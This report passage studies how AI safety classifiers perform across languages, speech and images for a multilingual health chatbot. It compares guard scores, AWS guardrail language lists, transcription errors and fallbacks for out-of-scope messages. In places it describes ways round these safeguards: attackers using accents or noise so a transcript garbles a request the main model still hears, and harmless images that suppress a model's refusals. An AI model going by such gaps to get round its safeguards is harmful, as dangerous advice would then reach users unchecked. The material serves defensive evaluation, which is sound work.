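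A mistranslated example keeps its original label. In MultiJail, the harmful-prompt set described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had been translated as "warm a car". Training a guard on that example would teach it to flag requests about warming up a car and would not help it recognize requests about stealing one.

Developers usually build safety classifiers from a multilingual base model. Such a model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even in different languages. Training on Hindi examples can therefore change how the classifier judges Marathi. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard depends heavily on this effect. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 1.19 million training examples, of which 49% are in Chinese or English and 47% are in 11 other languages. All remaining languages share less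 than 6%, yet the stated coverage is 119 languages and dialects. For most of them, the classifier has to rely on what the base model learned before safety training.

Transfer tends to work better between similar languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this to choose training languages for a small guard. They translated harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran them through a base model, XLM-R. They averaged the resulting numbers to get one point per language, then sorted the points into eight clusters. They trained the guard on one or two widely used languages from each cluster, 13 in all, including Hindi and Swahili.

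In a separate experiment, a guard trained only on Hindi reached an F1 score of 86.3 on six languages from Hindi's cluster, compared with 82.7 for a guard trained only on Chinese. On six languages from the Chinese cluster, the Chinese-trained guard scored less than a point higher than the Hindi-trained one. For Assamese, training on Assamese was less than a point better than training on Hindi.

These results suggest that a developer can build some protection for a language without any safety data in it. But Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for the training data and most of the non-English tests. A guard that does well on translated sentences may do worse on what people write themselves. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected examples, the larger CREST model scored only 56.8.

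### Stated and measured coverage

The Qwen Team compared several guards on chatbot answers in 17 languages. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | French | Average of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| PolyGuard (largest version tested) | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
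| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict setting) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 77.0 |

Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, covers eight languages according to *PL-Guard*, including Hindi but not Swahili. Llama Guard 4's reported scores were all lower than its predecessor's, and the gap between English and Arabic scores grew from 7 points to nearly 20. A deployer who upgraded without testing could lose protection in languages other than English.

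Hindi is one of the eight languages in the last column, so its own score is unknown.

A second test, RTP-LX, uses toxic prompts in 40 languages. Qwen3Guard scored 92.1 in English and 75.3 in Indonesian, and averaged 83.9 across 30 languages without individual scores. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the deployer decides whether controversial texts count as unsafe. The scores above count them as unsafe. When they count as safe, the English score falls by 17 points, but the average for the 30 languages falls by 40, to 43.9. A deployer who chose the setting from English results alone could make the guard much less effective in other languages.

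Llama Guard 4 scored just 37.6 on the English part of RTP-LX. Language cannot explain that poor result, but a different definition of harm might. Astroware AI did not use RTP-LX for its guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) because the guard looks for requests for harmful help. Someone who swears at a chatbot has not asked for anything dangerous. A deployer therefore has to check that the test and the guard use the same definition of harm before comparing languages.

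CREST has individual F1 scores for 11 languages that were not in its training data. The larger model's scores range from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, close to its 86.3 in English. However, F1 can hide excessive blocking. A guard that flagged everything would score 67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

Microsoft claims coverage more cautiously in its documentation for Azure AI Content Safety. It lists eight languages in which it has trained and tested its models, and says the models can work in many others but quality may vary. The eight do not include Hindi or Swahili. The next table compares the coverage developers state with the results available by language.

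| System | Stated coverage | Results by language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Eight languages for earlier versions, with Hindi but not Swahili | Ten languages individually, in the Qwen Team's tests |
| PolyGuard | 17 languages, with Hindi but not Swahili | A test set in all 17; ten languages individually in the Qwen Team's tests |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | Ten languages individually, 30 more as an average |
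| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 languages, with Hindi and Swahili | Groups of languages, but no African group |
| CREST | 100 languages, with Hindi and Swahili among the 13 trained | 11 untrained languages individually, on translated tests |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Eight languages trained and tested, others of varying quality | No scores in the language list |

Of the chatbot's languages, Swahili has the weakest safety-classifier coverage. Three of these systems are stated or implied to cover it, but the deployer would still need its own measurements. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety in African languages, may be a better starting point for this than another set of translated prompts.

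### Opposite errors in HaloGuard

A guard can fail in a new language by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. Astroware AI encountered both problems while developing HaloGuard 1.0. In preliminary tests, the guard missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones. When the developers tried translating only the harmful half of the training data, nearly every example in a non-Latin script was harmful, so the guard learned to treat the script as evidence of harm. It flagged harmless Chinese sentences, such as "the weather is nice today", with almost complete confidence.

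To fix this, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For instance, a question about how to commit arson might be paired with one about how investigators detect it. They then translated both from English into 46 other languages, so that a request's script no longer predicted its label.

The fix worked better for some languages than others. The table gives error rates from Astroware AI's multilingual tests of the two released models.

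| Language group | Safe prompts flagged, smaller model | Harmful prompts missed, smaller model | Safe prompts flagged, larger model | Harmful prompts missed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
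| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

Results for the language group that includes Chinese are now close to those for English, but the smaller model flags about two thirds of safe prompts in Indic languages. In a health chatbot, this could stop a parent who writes in Hindi from finding out how much fever medicine to give a child.

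The cause of the guard's weaker performance in Indic and Southeast Asian languages remains uncertain. Astroware AI attributes it to the small share of harmful examples in the training data for these languages (28.7% and 30.1%), but by its own figures the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), where the guard does much better. Adding more harmful examples therefore might not help.

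Quality control was hardest in languages with little data. The developers' translation model once refused, in Swahili, to translate a prompt. Their filter searched for English refusal phrases, so the Swahili refusal entered the data as a harmless example. The developers later noticed the error and built a better detector. In a trial with Amharic, a second model that checked translations for accuracy rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations, although manual review and other checks found them accurate. The developers turned off the second model's check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

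HaloGuard's training included almost no romanised Hindi or Hindi mixed with English, both of which appear in the chatbot's scope statement. The instructions to the translating models required Devanagari for Hindi and ruled out Latin letters, and none of the translated examples mixes languages. Hindi's place on HaloGuard's list of 46 languages is therefore little evidence that it works on either kind of Hindi.

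### Amazon's separate lists

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a set of safeguards that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can put around a language model. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines two levels of support. AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for languages listed as "optimized and supported", but has only tested them for those listed as "supported". The documentation says that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported."

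This is more informative than a single list, but AWS gives no error rates alongside the languages, so customers can't tell from either level how well a safeguard did in the tests. AWS strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use.

Each safeguard has its own list:

- **Content filters** look for broad kinds of harm. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* names hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model.
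- **Denied topics** are subjects that the customer describes and wants to block.
- **Word filters** block words that the customer lists.
- **Sensitive-information filters** find personal data such as names and addresses.
- **Contextual grounding checks** compare an answer with a source document, such as a medicine's official leaflet.
- **Automated Reasoning checks** translate an answer into formal logic and test it against the customer's rules.

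The table applies these lists to the chatbot's written languages. It assumes the more capable Standard tier where AWS offers one for language coverage.

| Safeguard | English | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Not listed | Tested |
| Denied topics | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Tested | Tested |
| Word filters | Tested | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
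| Sensitive-information filters | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Not listed | Not listed |
| Contextual grounding checks | Tuned and tested | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Automated Reasoning checks | US English only | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails lists 84 entries for content filters and 100 for denied topics, with some languages appearing in more than one script. Its word filters and grounding checks cover only English, French and Spanish. A deployer who reads only the longest list would miss that limit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) advertised support for "up to 60 languages", which a deployer could easily take to describe the whole package.

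Language coverage also depends on the tier. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. On the same page, AWS promises "extensive language support" in the Standard tier, which now includes grounding checks, but the language list has only three languages for those checks. The deployer should resolve this discrepancy by testing or by asking AWS.

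### The common scope of several safeguards

If the safety case relies on every safeguard, the common scope consists of the languages that appear on every list. Mathematically, this is the intersection of the lists. For the chatbot's languages, content filters, sensitive-information filters and grounding checks give:

{English, Hindi, Swahili} ∩ {English, Hindi} ∩ {English} = {English}

The last row of the table narrows the scope further, because AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* limits those checks to US English, while the chatbot's scope statement declares Indian, Kenyan and Tanzanian English. With all six safeguards in use, none of these varieties is strictly covered. The checks would probably work on many Kenyan messages, but the deployer would have to show this.

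The deployer may not need every safeguard for every claim. A denied topic could block requests for lethal doses in all four written forms in the table. Protection against leaking personal data would cover English and Hindi, and protection against answers that contradict a medicine leaflet would cover only English. A safety case can state these three scopes separately, but the deployer then needs other evidence that Swahili answers give correct doses. Content filters would not provide that evidence, because wrong medical advice is not among their categories.

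Where two safeguards can each block the same harm, one may be enough. A misconduct filter does not list romanised Hindi as supported, but a denied topic does, so the deployer could still claim some protection. There would be one layer of protection in romanised Hindi and two in English, so the safety case should not assign them the same expected failure rate. The deployer might also translate messages into English before classifying them, but would then need to test for translation errors.

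Even a carefully tested scope can go out of date when the guard model changes. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says AWS periodically updates the models behind the safeguards and customers receive the updates automatically. The chatbot's scope statement applies only to the guard version named in the safety case. If the deployer cannot keep that version, it needs to rerun Hindi and Swahili tests regularly and review the claim if the results change.

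### Separating model failures from guard failures

When a dangerous answer reaches a Swahili speaker, the deployer needs to know whether to repair the model or the guard.

Zhang and colleagues studied the model's part of the problem by borrowing a method from educational testing. In an exam, a wrong answer may reflect a weak student or a hard question. They treated each language model as a student and each harmful prompt as a question, then estimated the probability of a safe response:

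P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for a particular language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language. α controls how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result into a probability.

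Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and every other term is 0. The model responds safely to an English prompt 88% of the time. If Swahili is slightly harder, with γ at 0.3, the figure falls to 85%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with τ at 1.2, it falls to 62%. More safety training in Swahili might help with the first drop, but addressing the second requires examining the prompt itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that prompts about physical matters, such as theft and weapons, tended to have a larger τ than more abstract ones, such as discrimination. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts were harder than in English after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. In Swahili the share was 34%, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. These results are a further reason to test Swahili separately for each type of harm.

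Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though some severe mistranslations had large effects. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

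The method could also predict results for a language left out of the analysis. It ranked a randomly chosen safe response above an unsafe one about 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions could help a deployer decide which Swahili prompts to test first, but they are not precise enough to replace the tests. The study also measured how models responded, not how well separate guards classified those responses.

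If the model gives unsafe answers to a share m of harmful requests, and the guard misses a share g of those answers, the system as a whole shows users unsafe answers to a share m × g of harmful requests. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Case | Unsafe answers from the model (m) | Share missed by the guard (g) | Unsafe answers shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Swahili, weak guard | 2% | 50% | 1% |
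| Swahili, weak model | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Both Swahili products fail ten times as often as the English one, but they need different fixes. Replacing the guard would greatly help the first but help the second much less. Testing only the finished products would not show this difference.

To find the cause, the deployer can first send dangerous Swahili requests to the model with the guard turned off. It can then test the guard on a fixed set of safe and unsafe answers in English and Swahili, with labels checked by native speakers. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a similar design to test guards that check an AI agent's actions. They translated only the user's request and found that many smaller guards changed their verdicts, while the largest barely did.

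The fixed set should include unsafe answers from the deployer's own model, because g depends on what the guard has to judge. A guard may catch 95% of obviously dangerous answers from a public benchmark but miss a polite, fluent paragraph with one wrong dose. The finished product needs a third test, since the guard may block a correct emergency message the model wrote in Hindi.

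## Can text safeguards protect image and speech inputs?

A guard model built for text can check speech or images only after other software has turned them into text. This conversion lets a developer reuse existing safeguards, but the guard can't catch anything lost in conversion. The loss matters more if the main model receives the original sound or image than if it also works from the converted text.

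### How conversion works

Suppose a user asks the health chatbot a question aloud in Swahili. Speech-recognition software or a transcriber writes down the words. The language gate and the guard check this transcript as if the user had typed it, and if both accept it, the main model answers. For a photograph, character recognition can extract any writing, or a captioning model can describe the picture in words.

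In a text-only design, the main model receives only the transcript. If the transcriber drops a dangerous word, the guard misses it, but the model never receives it either. The main risk is a wrong answer, for example because the transcriber wrote "fifty" when the user said "fifteen".

In a split design, the guard checks a transcript while the main model processes the original recording. A request that the transcriber garbles can pass the guard and still reach the model intact. An attacker could look for accents, noises or languages that the model handles better than the transcriber does.

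Answers are easier to check than inputs. If the chatbot writes its answer before a synthetic voice reads it out, the guard can check the exact words. A model that produces speech directly needs a second transcription, of its answer, for the guard to check.

### Early examples: GPT-4o and ECSO

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early design in which GPT-4o took in sound directly, while OpenAI's existing moderation classifier checked transcripts of what the user and the model said. To test the model itself, OpenAI turned written safety tests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the written tests and 93% of the spoken ones, so the refusals it had learned from text mostly carried over to speech.

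OpenAI warned that synthetic speech might not represent real users' intonation, background noise or interruptions. It also had anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, noise and echoes made the model less safe. Its moderation could needlessly cut off non-English conversations.

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied conversion to images. They gave five open models harmful questions paired with harmless pictures that weren't needed to answer them. Four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. The language models inside these systems had learned to refuse harmful text, but adding an image seemed to suppress those refusals.

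Their method, ECSO, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the image present.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the image, using the question to decide which details to include.
4. The model answers again from the question and caption, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

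The table shows the share of harmless answers from one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, across eight kinds of harm. The starting figures are averages of the results for each kind. (The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1% in the last two rows, which fit neither those results nor the gains it reports.)

| Type of image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Harmful phrase shown as text | 48.1% | 90.3% |
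| Generated picture with the phrase below it | 48.8% | 86.4% |

Removing the image was important to the method. On the set with harmless pictures, LLaVA gave harmless answers 91.8% of the time when it saw only the caption and 85.6% when it also saw the image. False alarms affected at most 4.6% of ordinary questions in any model and test.

ECSO can only be as good as the model's own safety training. Gou and colleagues left out five of the test set's 13 kinds of harm because even text-only models did badly on them. The method also depends on the model detecting that its first answer is harmful. If the health chatbot misread a medicine packet and gave a plausible but wrong dose, it would probably classify the answer as harmless and never reach step 3.

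By late 2025, leading models no longer showed such a collapse when given images. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answered safely in 92.1% of benchmark tests with images and 91.6% of those with text alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% with images and 88.1% with text alone. The image and text tests used different prompts, so small differences in scores mean little. Developers have also built guards that take in images and sound directly, without needing a caption or transcript.

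### How much protection conversion loses

Suppose a transcriber preserves the dangerous meaning of 90% of harmful spoken requests, and the guard catches 95% of those. The chain catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, or about 86%. This assumes that the guard catches none of the garbled requests and that the harm always lies in the words. A fuller formula drops both assumptions:

share caught = (1 − h) × [f × c + (1 − f) × g]

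Here h is the share of harmful inputs whose harm is conveyed by something other than the words, such as a threatening tone, and f is the share of the rest that the converter preserves. The guard catches a share c of preserved inputs and a share g of garbled ones. The values below are hypothetical.

| Case | h | f | c | g | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0% | 90% | 95% | 0% | 86% |
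| Guard catches half of garbled requests | 0% | 90% | 95% | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth of the harm is not in the words | 10% | 90% | 95% | 0% | 77% |
| Weaker transcriber and guard | 0% | 60% | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Developers rarely measure f. They usually report the word error rate, which compares a transcript with what the person said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

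This rate counts every word equally. If someone says "Do not give more than two tablets" and the transcriber drops "not", the error rate is only 14%, but the meaning is reversed. If each word has a 5% chance of error and three words are essential, all three are transcribed correctly 86% of the time (0.95³). With a 20% chance of error per word, that falls to 51%.

Errors can also cluster on the words that matter most. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested systems that find an object in an aerial or satellite image from a spoken description. A system with a weak transcriber, which often got position words such as "bottom" wrong, scored 53.0, compared with 81.0 when it received the true text. With a transcriber trained on the task's limited vocabulary, it scored 80.8, better than the 72.0 of a system that worked directly from speech. Converting speech to text can therefore lose almost nothing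 when the vocabulary is narrow and the transcriber has learned it. The chatbot's deployer could train a transcriber on drug names, doses and symptoms, but users would also describe their problems in many other words.

The loss also varies by language. *Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that using transcripts instead of the true text lowered accuracy from 84% to 83% in German, but from 77% to 67% in Arabic.

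### Transcription errors by language and accent

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 transcribers on unscripted telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages. It accepted alternative spellings, so the error rates below mostly reflect real mistakes.

| Transcriber | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Tamil | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
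| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 36.0% | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| OmniASR LLM 7B | 13.7% | 31.4% | 43.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 19.6% | 49.1% | 51.9% | 295.9% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because a transcriber can add more words than the person spoke. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the most extreme rates to invented text and failures to detect the language. Invented text may cause the guard to block a harmless caller or the model to answer a question the caller didn't ask.

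Error rates vary widely among speakers of the same language, which a single average for the language doesn't show. Average error rates in Indian districts ranged from about 4% to 44%. Rates were 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region. Error rates were also higher for short recordings. Amazon's was 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips under two seconds, which might include calls for help.

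For Swahili, the choice of transcriber matters even more. *BuzzASR* (2026) reports error rates from 6.7% to 55.4% on the same test recordings, with OpenAI's Whisper at 22.9%. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares 52 transcribers across 39 African languages. The best had median error rates of about a third, while the twelfth-ranked model's was 96%. Many of these models had no training in African languages, but a deployer could still connect one to a chatbot and get a transcript for every call.

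Some languages have very few automatic transcribers. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) presents a transcriber for 44 Indian languages and dialects that no competing system officially supported. Its median error rate on 32 of them was 51%, though most had less than half an hour of test speech.

A speaker's accent affects which language the transcriber detects. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), a small version of Whisper correctly detected English in 98.5% of clips from US speakers, 96.7% from Indian and other South Asian speakers, and 61.4% from Malaysian speakers. A deployer that declares spoken English therefore needs to test the transcriber separately on Indian, Kenyan and Tanzanian speakers.

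### Errors in reading text from images

Character recognition has a similar problem with scripts. The open model PALO, described earlier, often invented a scene when it could not read the text in an image. A guard that receives such a description cannot detect what the text says.

Small character error rates also add up over a word. If a recogniser gets 90% of characters right and its errors are independent, it reads a ten-character drug name perfectly only 35% of the time. A spelling checker can repair many drug names, but it can't detect when a blurred "50 mg" has been misread as "5 mg", since both look like valid doses. The deployer therefore needs to measure errors in names and doses for each script, using the kind of photographs people take at home.

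### The converter's languages become part of the scope

The converter's language list limits the declared scope, just as a guard's does. If the transcriber works in English and Hindi but fails in Swahili, the chatbot's scope excludes spoken Swahili but can still include typed Swahili.

The chatbot's scope statement currently excludes images. To include photographs of medicine packets, the deployer would have to list the scripts that the character recogniser can read. If the recogniser could not read Tamil script, the main model in a split design might still read a Tamil label and give advice that no guard had properly checked.

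A converter can also hide an undeclared language from the language gate. If a transcriber set to Hindi receives Bhojpuri speech, as in some of the tests by Bhogale and colleagues, the transcript might look like Hindi. The deployer should therefore check the language of the recording as well as that of the transcript.

### Harm that words do not carry

Even a perfect transcript omits the speaker's tone and apparent age, along with sounds such as screams or gunfire. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian speech tests, found that models with more accurate transcription did better at tasks that depend on words, such as translation, but the link was much weaker for tasks that depend on how someone speaks. If a caller to the health chatbot is struggling to breathe, that may matter more than the question they ask.

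Pictures can change the meaning of harmless words. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I want to fly" and attaches a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. Character recognition would find no text in the photograph. A caption might mention the rooftop, but the guard would need to read the caption and the message together to recognise a possible suicide risk.

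A developer can keep the transcript and add a detector for other sounds. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a text guard that checks Whisper transcripts with a classifier that detects children's voices, public figures' voices and dangerous sounds. The system can then apply rules that depend on both the words and the sound, such as blocking sexual content in a child's voice. The chatbot's deployer could write a similar rule to have the chatbot tell a caller who sounds like a child to fetch an adult before taking any medicine.

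On the speech part of their benchmark, the text guard classified the content correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemini 3, which received the audio directly. Their sound detector identified the type of voice correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3. The second comparison may be unfair to general models because it required them to name celebrities from their voices. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people that way.

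Kang and colleagues also trained the guard on imperfect transcripts. They converted training texts into synthetic speech and back into text, which introduced typical transcription errors. This raised the guard's accuracy on the speech part from 90.2% to 93.6%. But the text guard still worked less well in some languages. Its F1 score was 0.86 in English and 0.56 in Hindi, the lowest of the 17 languages tested. Swahili was not tested.

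### Guards that read images and sound directly

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, argue against transcribing speech before checking it because transcription discards tone, urgency and background sounds. Their guard takes in text, images, video and audio. The larger version had nearly perfect F1 scores on two sets of harmful audio requests, but only 45.4 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, even though its training data included examples from MuTox. OmniGuard, which also takes in all four kinds of input, scored 87.8 on written tests read by a synthetic voice and 43.7 on the English part of MuTox. These collections may define harm differently, so differences in sound may not explain the gap. Still, high scores on synthetic speech are weak evidence of how well a guard will perform with real callers.

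Results on images vary just as much. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged an F1 of 92.4 on image tests, compared with 38.8 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Much of this lead may come from GuardReasoner-Omni's training, which used data from most of the collections the tests were drawn from. But Meta's own results for Llama Guard 4 were also weak. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, it caught 69% of harmful answers in English text, 43% in text in seven other languages, and 41% when the prompt included a single image.

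A guard that accepts images may also be unable to judge an image sent without a conversation. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about images. When the OmniGuard team gave it images with no conversation, it labelled them all safe. A deployer should therefore test a guard on the combinations that users will send, such as a typed question with a photograph of a packet.

### When each design supports the stronger claim

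| Design | Strongest claim it can support | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only: guard and model both receive the transcript | Spoken requests pass the same guard as typed ones before reaching the model | Transcription errors in names, doses and words such as "not", for each language |
| Split: guard receives the transcript, model receives the recording | The guard catches a measured share of harmful speech | Tests of the whole product with real recordings, including noise and accents |
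| Direct: guard and model both receive the recording | The guard catches a measured share of harm in words, tone and other sounds | Tests of the guard in each spoken language, with harm of each kind |

A text-only design, in which the model receives only a transcript of the recording, usually supports the strongest claim about deliberate misuse through words. The model cannot act on anything the transcript leaves out, and the deployer can reuse much of its evidence from typed tests. The same design works for photographs if the model receives only the text extracted from them. A transcription error can still lead to dangerous advice, so the chatbot should read back the drug and dose and ask the user to confirm them.

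A guard that receives the original audio or image can support a claim about harm in tone, background sounds or pictures that a transcript cannot. It is also the better choice when the main model must receive the original, provided the guard has performed well in the declared languages. For spoken Swahili, a well-tested transcriber and text guard would provide better evidence than an audio guard that nobody has tested in Swahili.

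A deployer can run both kinds of guard and block an input if either flags it. As with combined language-identification tools, this catches more but also causes more false alarms. The safety case therefore needs error rates for the combination, measured on recordings of people who speak the declared languages.

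## What should a system do with an input outside its declared scope?

When a message in Tamil reaches the health chatbot, its deployer has at least six fallbacks, and none is safe in every situation. Refusing protects people from bad advice but leaves them without help, and translating makes safety depend on the translator. The table shows what each fallback gives a Tamil speaker and what must be true for the deployer to claim it is safe.

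| Fallback | What the Tamil speaker gets | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A message that the chatbot can't help | The person understands the message and comes to no serious harm without an answer |
| Ask for another language | A request to write in English, Hindi or Swahili | The person knows one of them well enough to describe the problem and follow the answer |
| Translate | An English answer translated into Tamil | Translation preserves danger signs, drug names and doses in both directions, even in slang |
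| Restrict | General information, without doses or diagnoses | The restriction works in Tamil |
| Hand over | An answer from another model or a nurse | The deployer has tested the other model in Tamil, or the nurse speaks Tamil and is available |
| Answer and log | An ordinary answer, which a reviewer may read later | Dangerous answers are rare enough to tolerate until someone finds them |

A deployer can combine these, for example by translating routine questions and passing urgent ones to a nurse. The language gate also flags some messages in declared languages by mistake, so the fallback has to be acceptable to a Hindi speaker whose message was in scope.

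### Refusing or asking for another language

Refusal is the easiest fallback to build and test, and a fixed refusal message can't contain a wrong dose. But refusing is safe only if the person can do without an answer, which is true of someone curious about vitamins but not of someone in an emergency.

Asking users to switch languages works well for bilingual people. A Kenyan who writes in Sheng, the Nairobi slang outside the chatbot's scope, can usually repeat the question in Swahili or English. But someone with only basic English may describe a symptom wrongly or read "two tablets a day" as "two tablets at once". If fluent speakers wrote all the English tests, the results are weak evidence that the chatbot is safe for this person. The deployer should also test the chatbot with people writing in their second or third language.

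### Translating the message

A translation fallback handles a Tamil message in five steps. Software translates the message into English, a guard model checks the English, the main model answers, the guard model checks the answer, and the software translates the answer into Tamil. The deployer can reuse its English evidence for the three middle steps but needs new evidence for the two translation steps.

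*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gives a rough idea of how often translation removes the harmful intent from a request. Language models translated 296 harmful English requests into several lower-resource languages, and a different model audited the translations. Harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of them, depending on the language. As with transcription, errors in translation add to the guard's own errors. If harmful intent survives in 93.6% of Tamil requests and the guard catches 95% of those, it catches about 89% overall. The true figure could be lower, because the audit covered clean sentences translated out of English, while the chatbot has to translate slang and spelling mistakes into English.

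The deployer could easily overestimate this fallback by testing it with English prompts machine-translated into Tamil. The translator might turn them back into something close to the original English, so the test would mostly measure the English guard again. According to *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated prompts also miss some failures that prompts with local groups and events expose. Tamil speakers should therefore write the test messages.

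Errors in translating the answer matter just as much. A simple program can check that every number in the English answer also appears in the Tamil one, but not that "do not take more than" has kept its meaning.

### Is it better to translate before checking?

A guard could also check the Tamil message directly. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared how well the two approaches detect toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. The researchers used ten collections of human-written text in 17 languages, including Hindi and Tamil but not Swahili, and measured how reliably each approach ranked toxic texts above harmless ones.

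Translating text into English before classifying it gave better results than classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers had no training on the same kind of text. When they did have such training, translation was better in only three of seven languages. The gain from translation was also larger in languages with more text online. The web collection the researchers used to measure the amount of online text has about 406 million documents in Spanish and 5 million in Tamil, so translation would probably help a Tamil speaker less than a Spanish speaker.

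The results differed when Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, judged toxicity. Translation then helped most in low-resource languages, where it beat judging the original text in six of seven. The model could apparently translate these languages better than it could judge toxicity in them.

Llama sometimes refused to translate toxic text. This could defeat the fallback, because the guard would receive "I can't help with that" instead of the dangerous request and classify it as safe. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language but improved detection in only 11 of the 17, mostly higher-resource ones. The chatbot's deployer should treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign and send the message to a person.

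The specialised classifiers in this comparison were small, and direct guards have since improved. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, multilingual training reduced missed harmful responses from 1,531 to 360, out of about 4,800 in 17 languages. But the performance of direct guards still varies greatly by language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guards' judgements with those of people, using models' responses to 50 harmful prompts per language. The better guard agreed with the human judges 100% of the time in Korean and 70% in Swahili. The judges read all the responses in Korean translation, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement.

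Neither approach is best for every language, so the deployer has to compare them on the same Tamil messages, including dangerous health questions as well as insults.

### Restricting the answer

A deployer might let the chatbot answer in Tamil but make its guard stricter, which works only if the guard can tell harmful Tamil from harmless Tamil. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages, from a keyword list to two current guard models. Their test cases included harmful and harmless messages that share the same loaded words, such as a slur used as an insult or in solidarity. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system told the two apart less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in romanised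 Hindi, which is one of the chatbot's declared forms of input.

A guard that performs no better than chance gives harmful and harmless messages similar scores. If the deployer lowers the threshold until the guard catches 90% of harmful messages, the guard will also block about 90% of harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues warn that raising sensitivity in a poorly served language, without data to tell harm from ordinary speech, silences more of that language's speakers.

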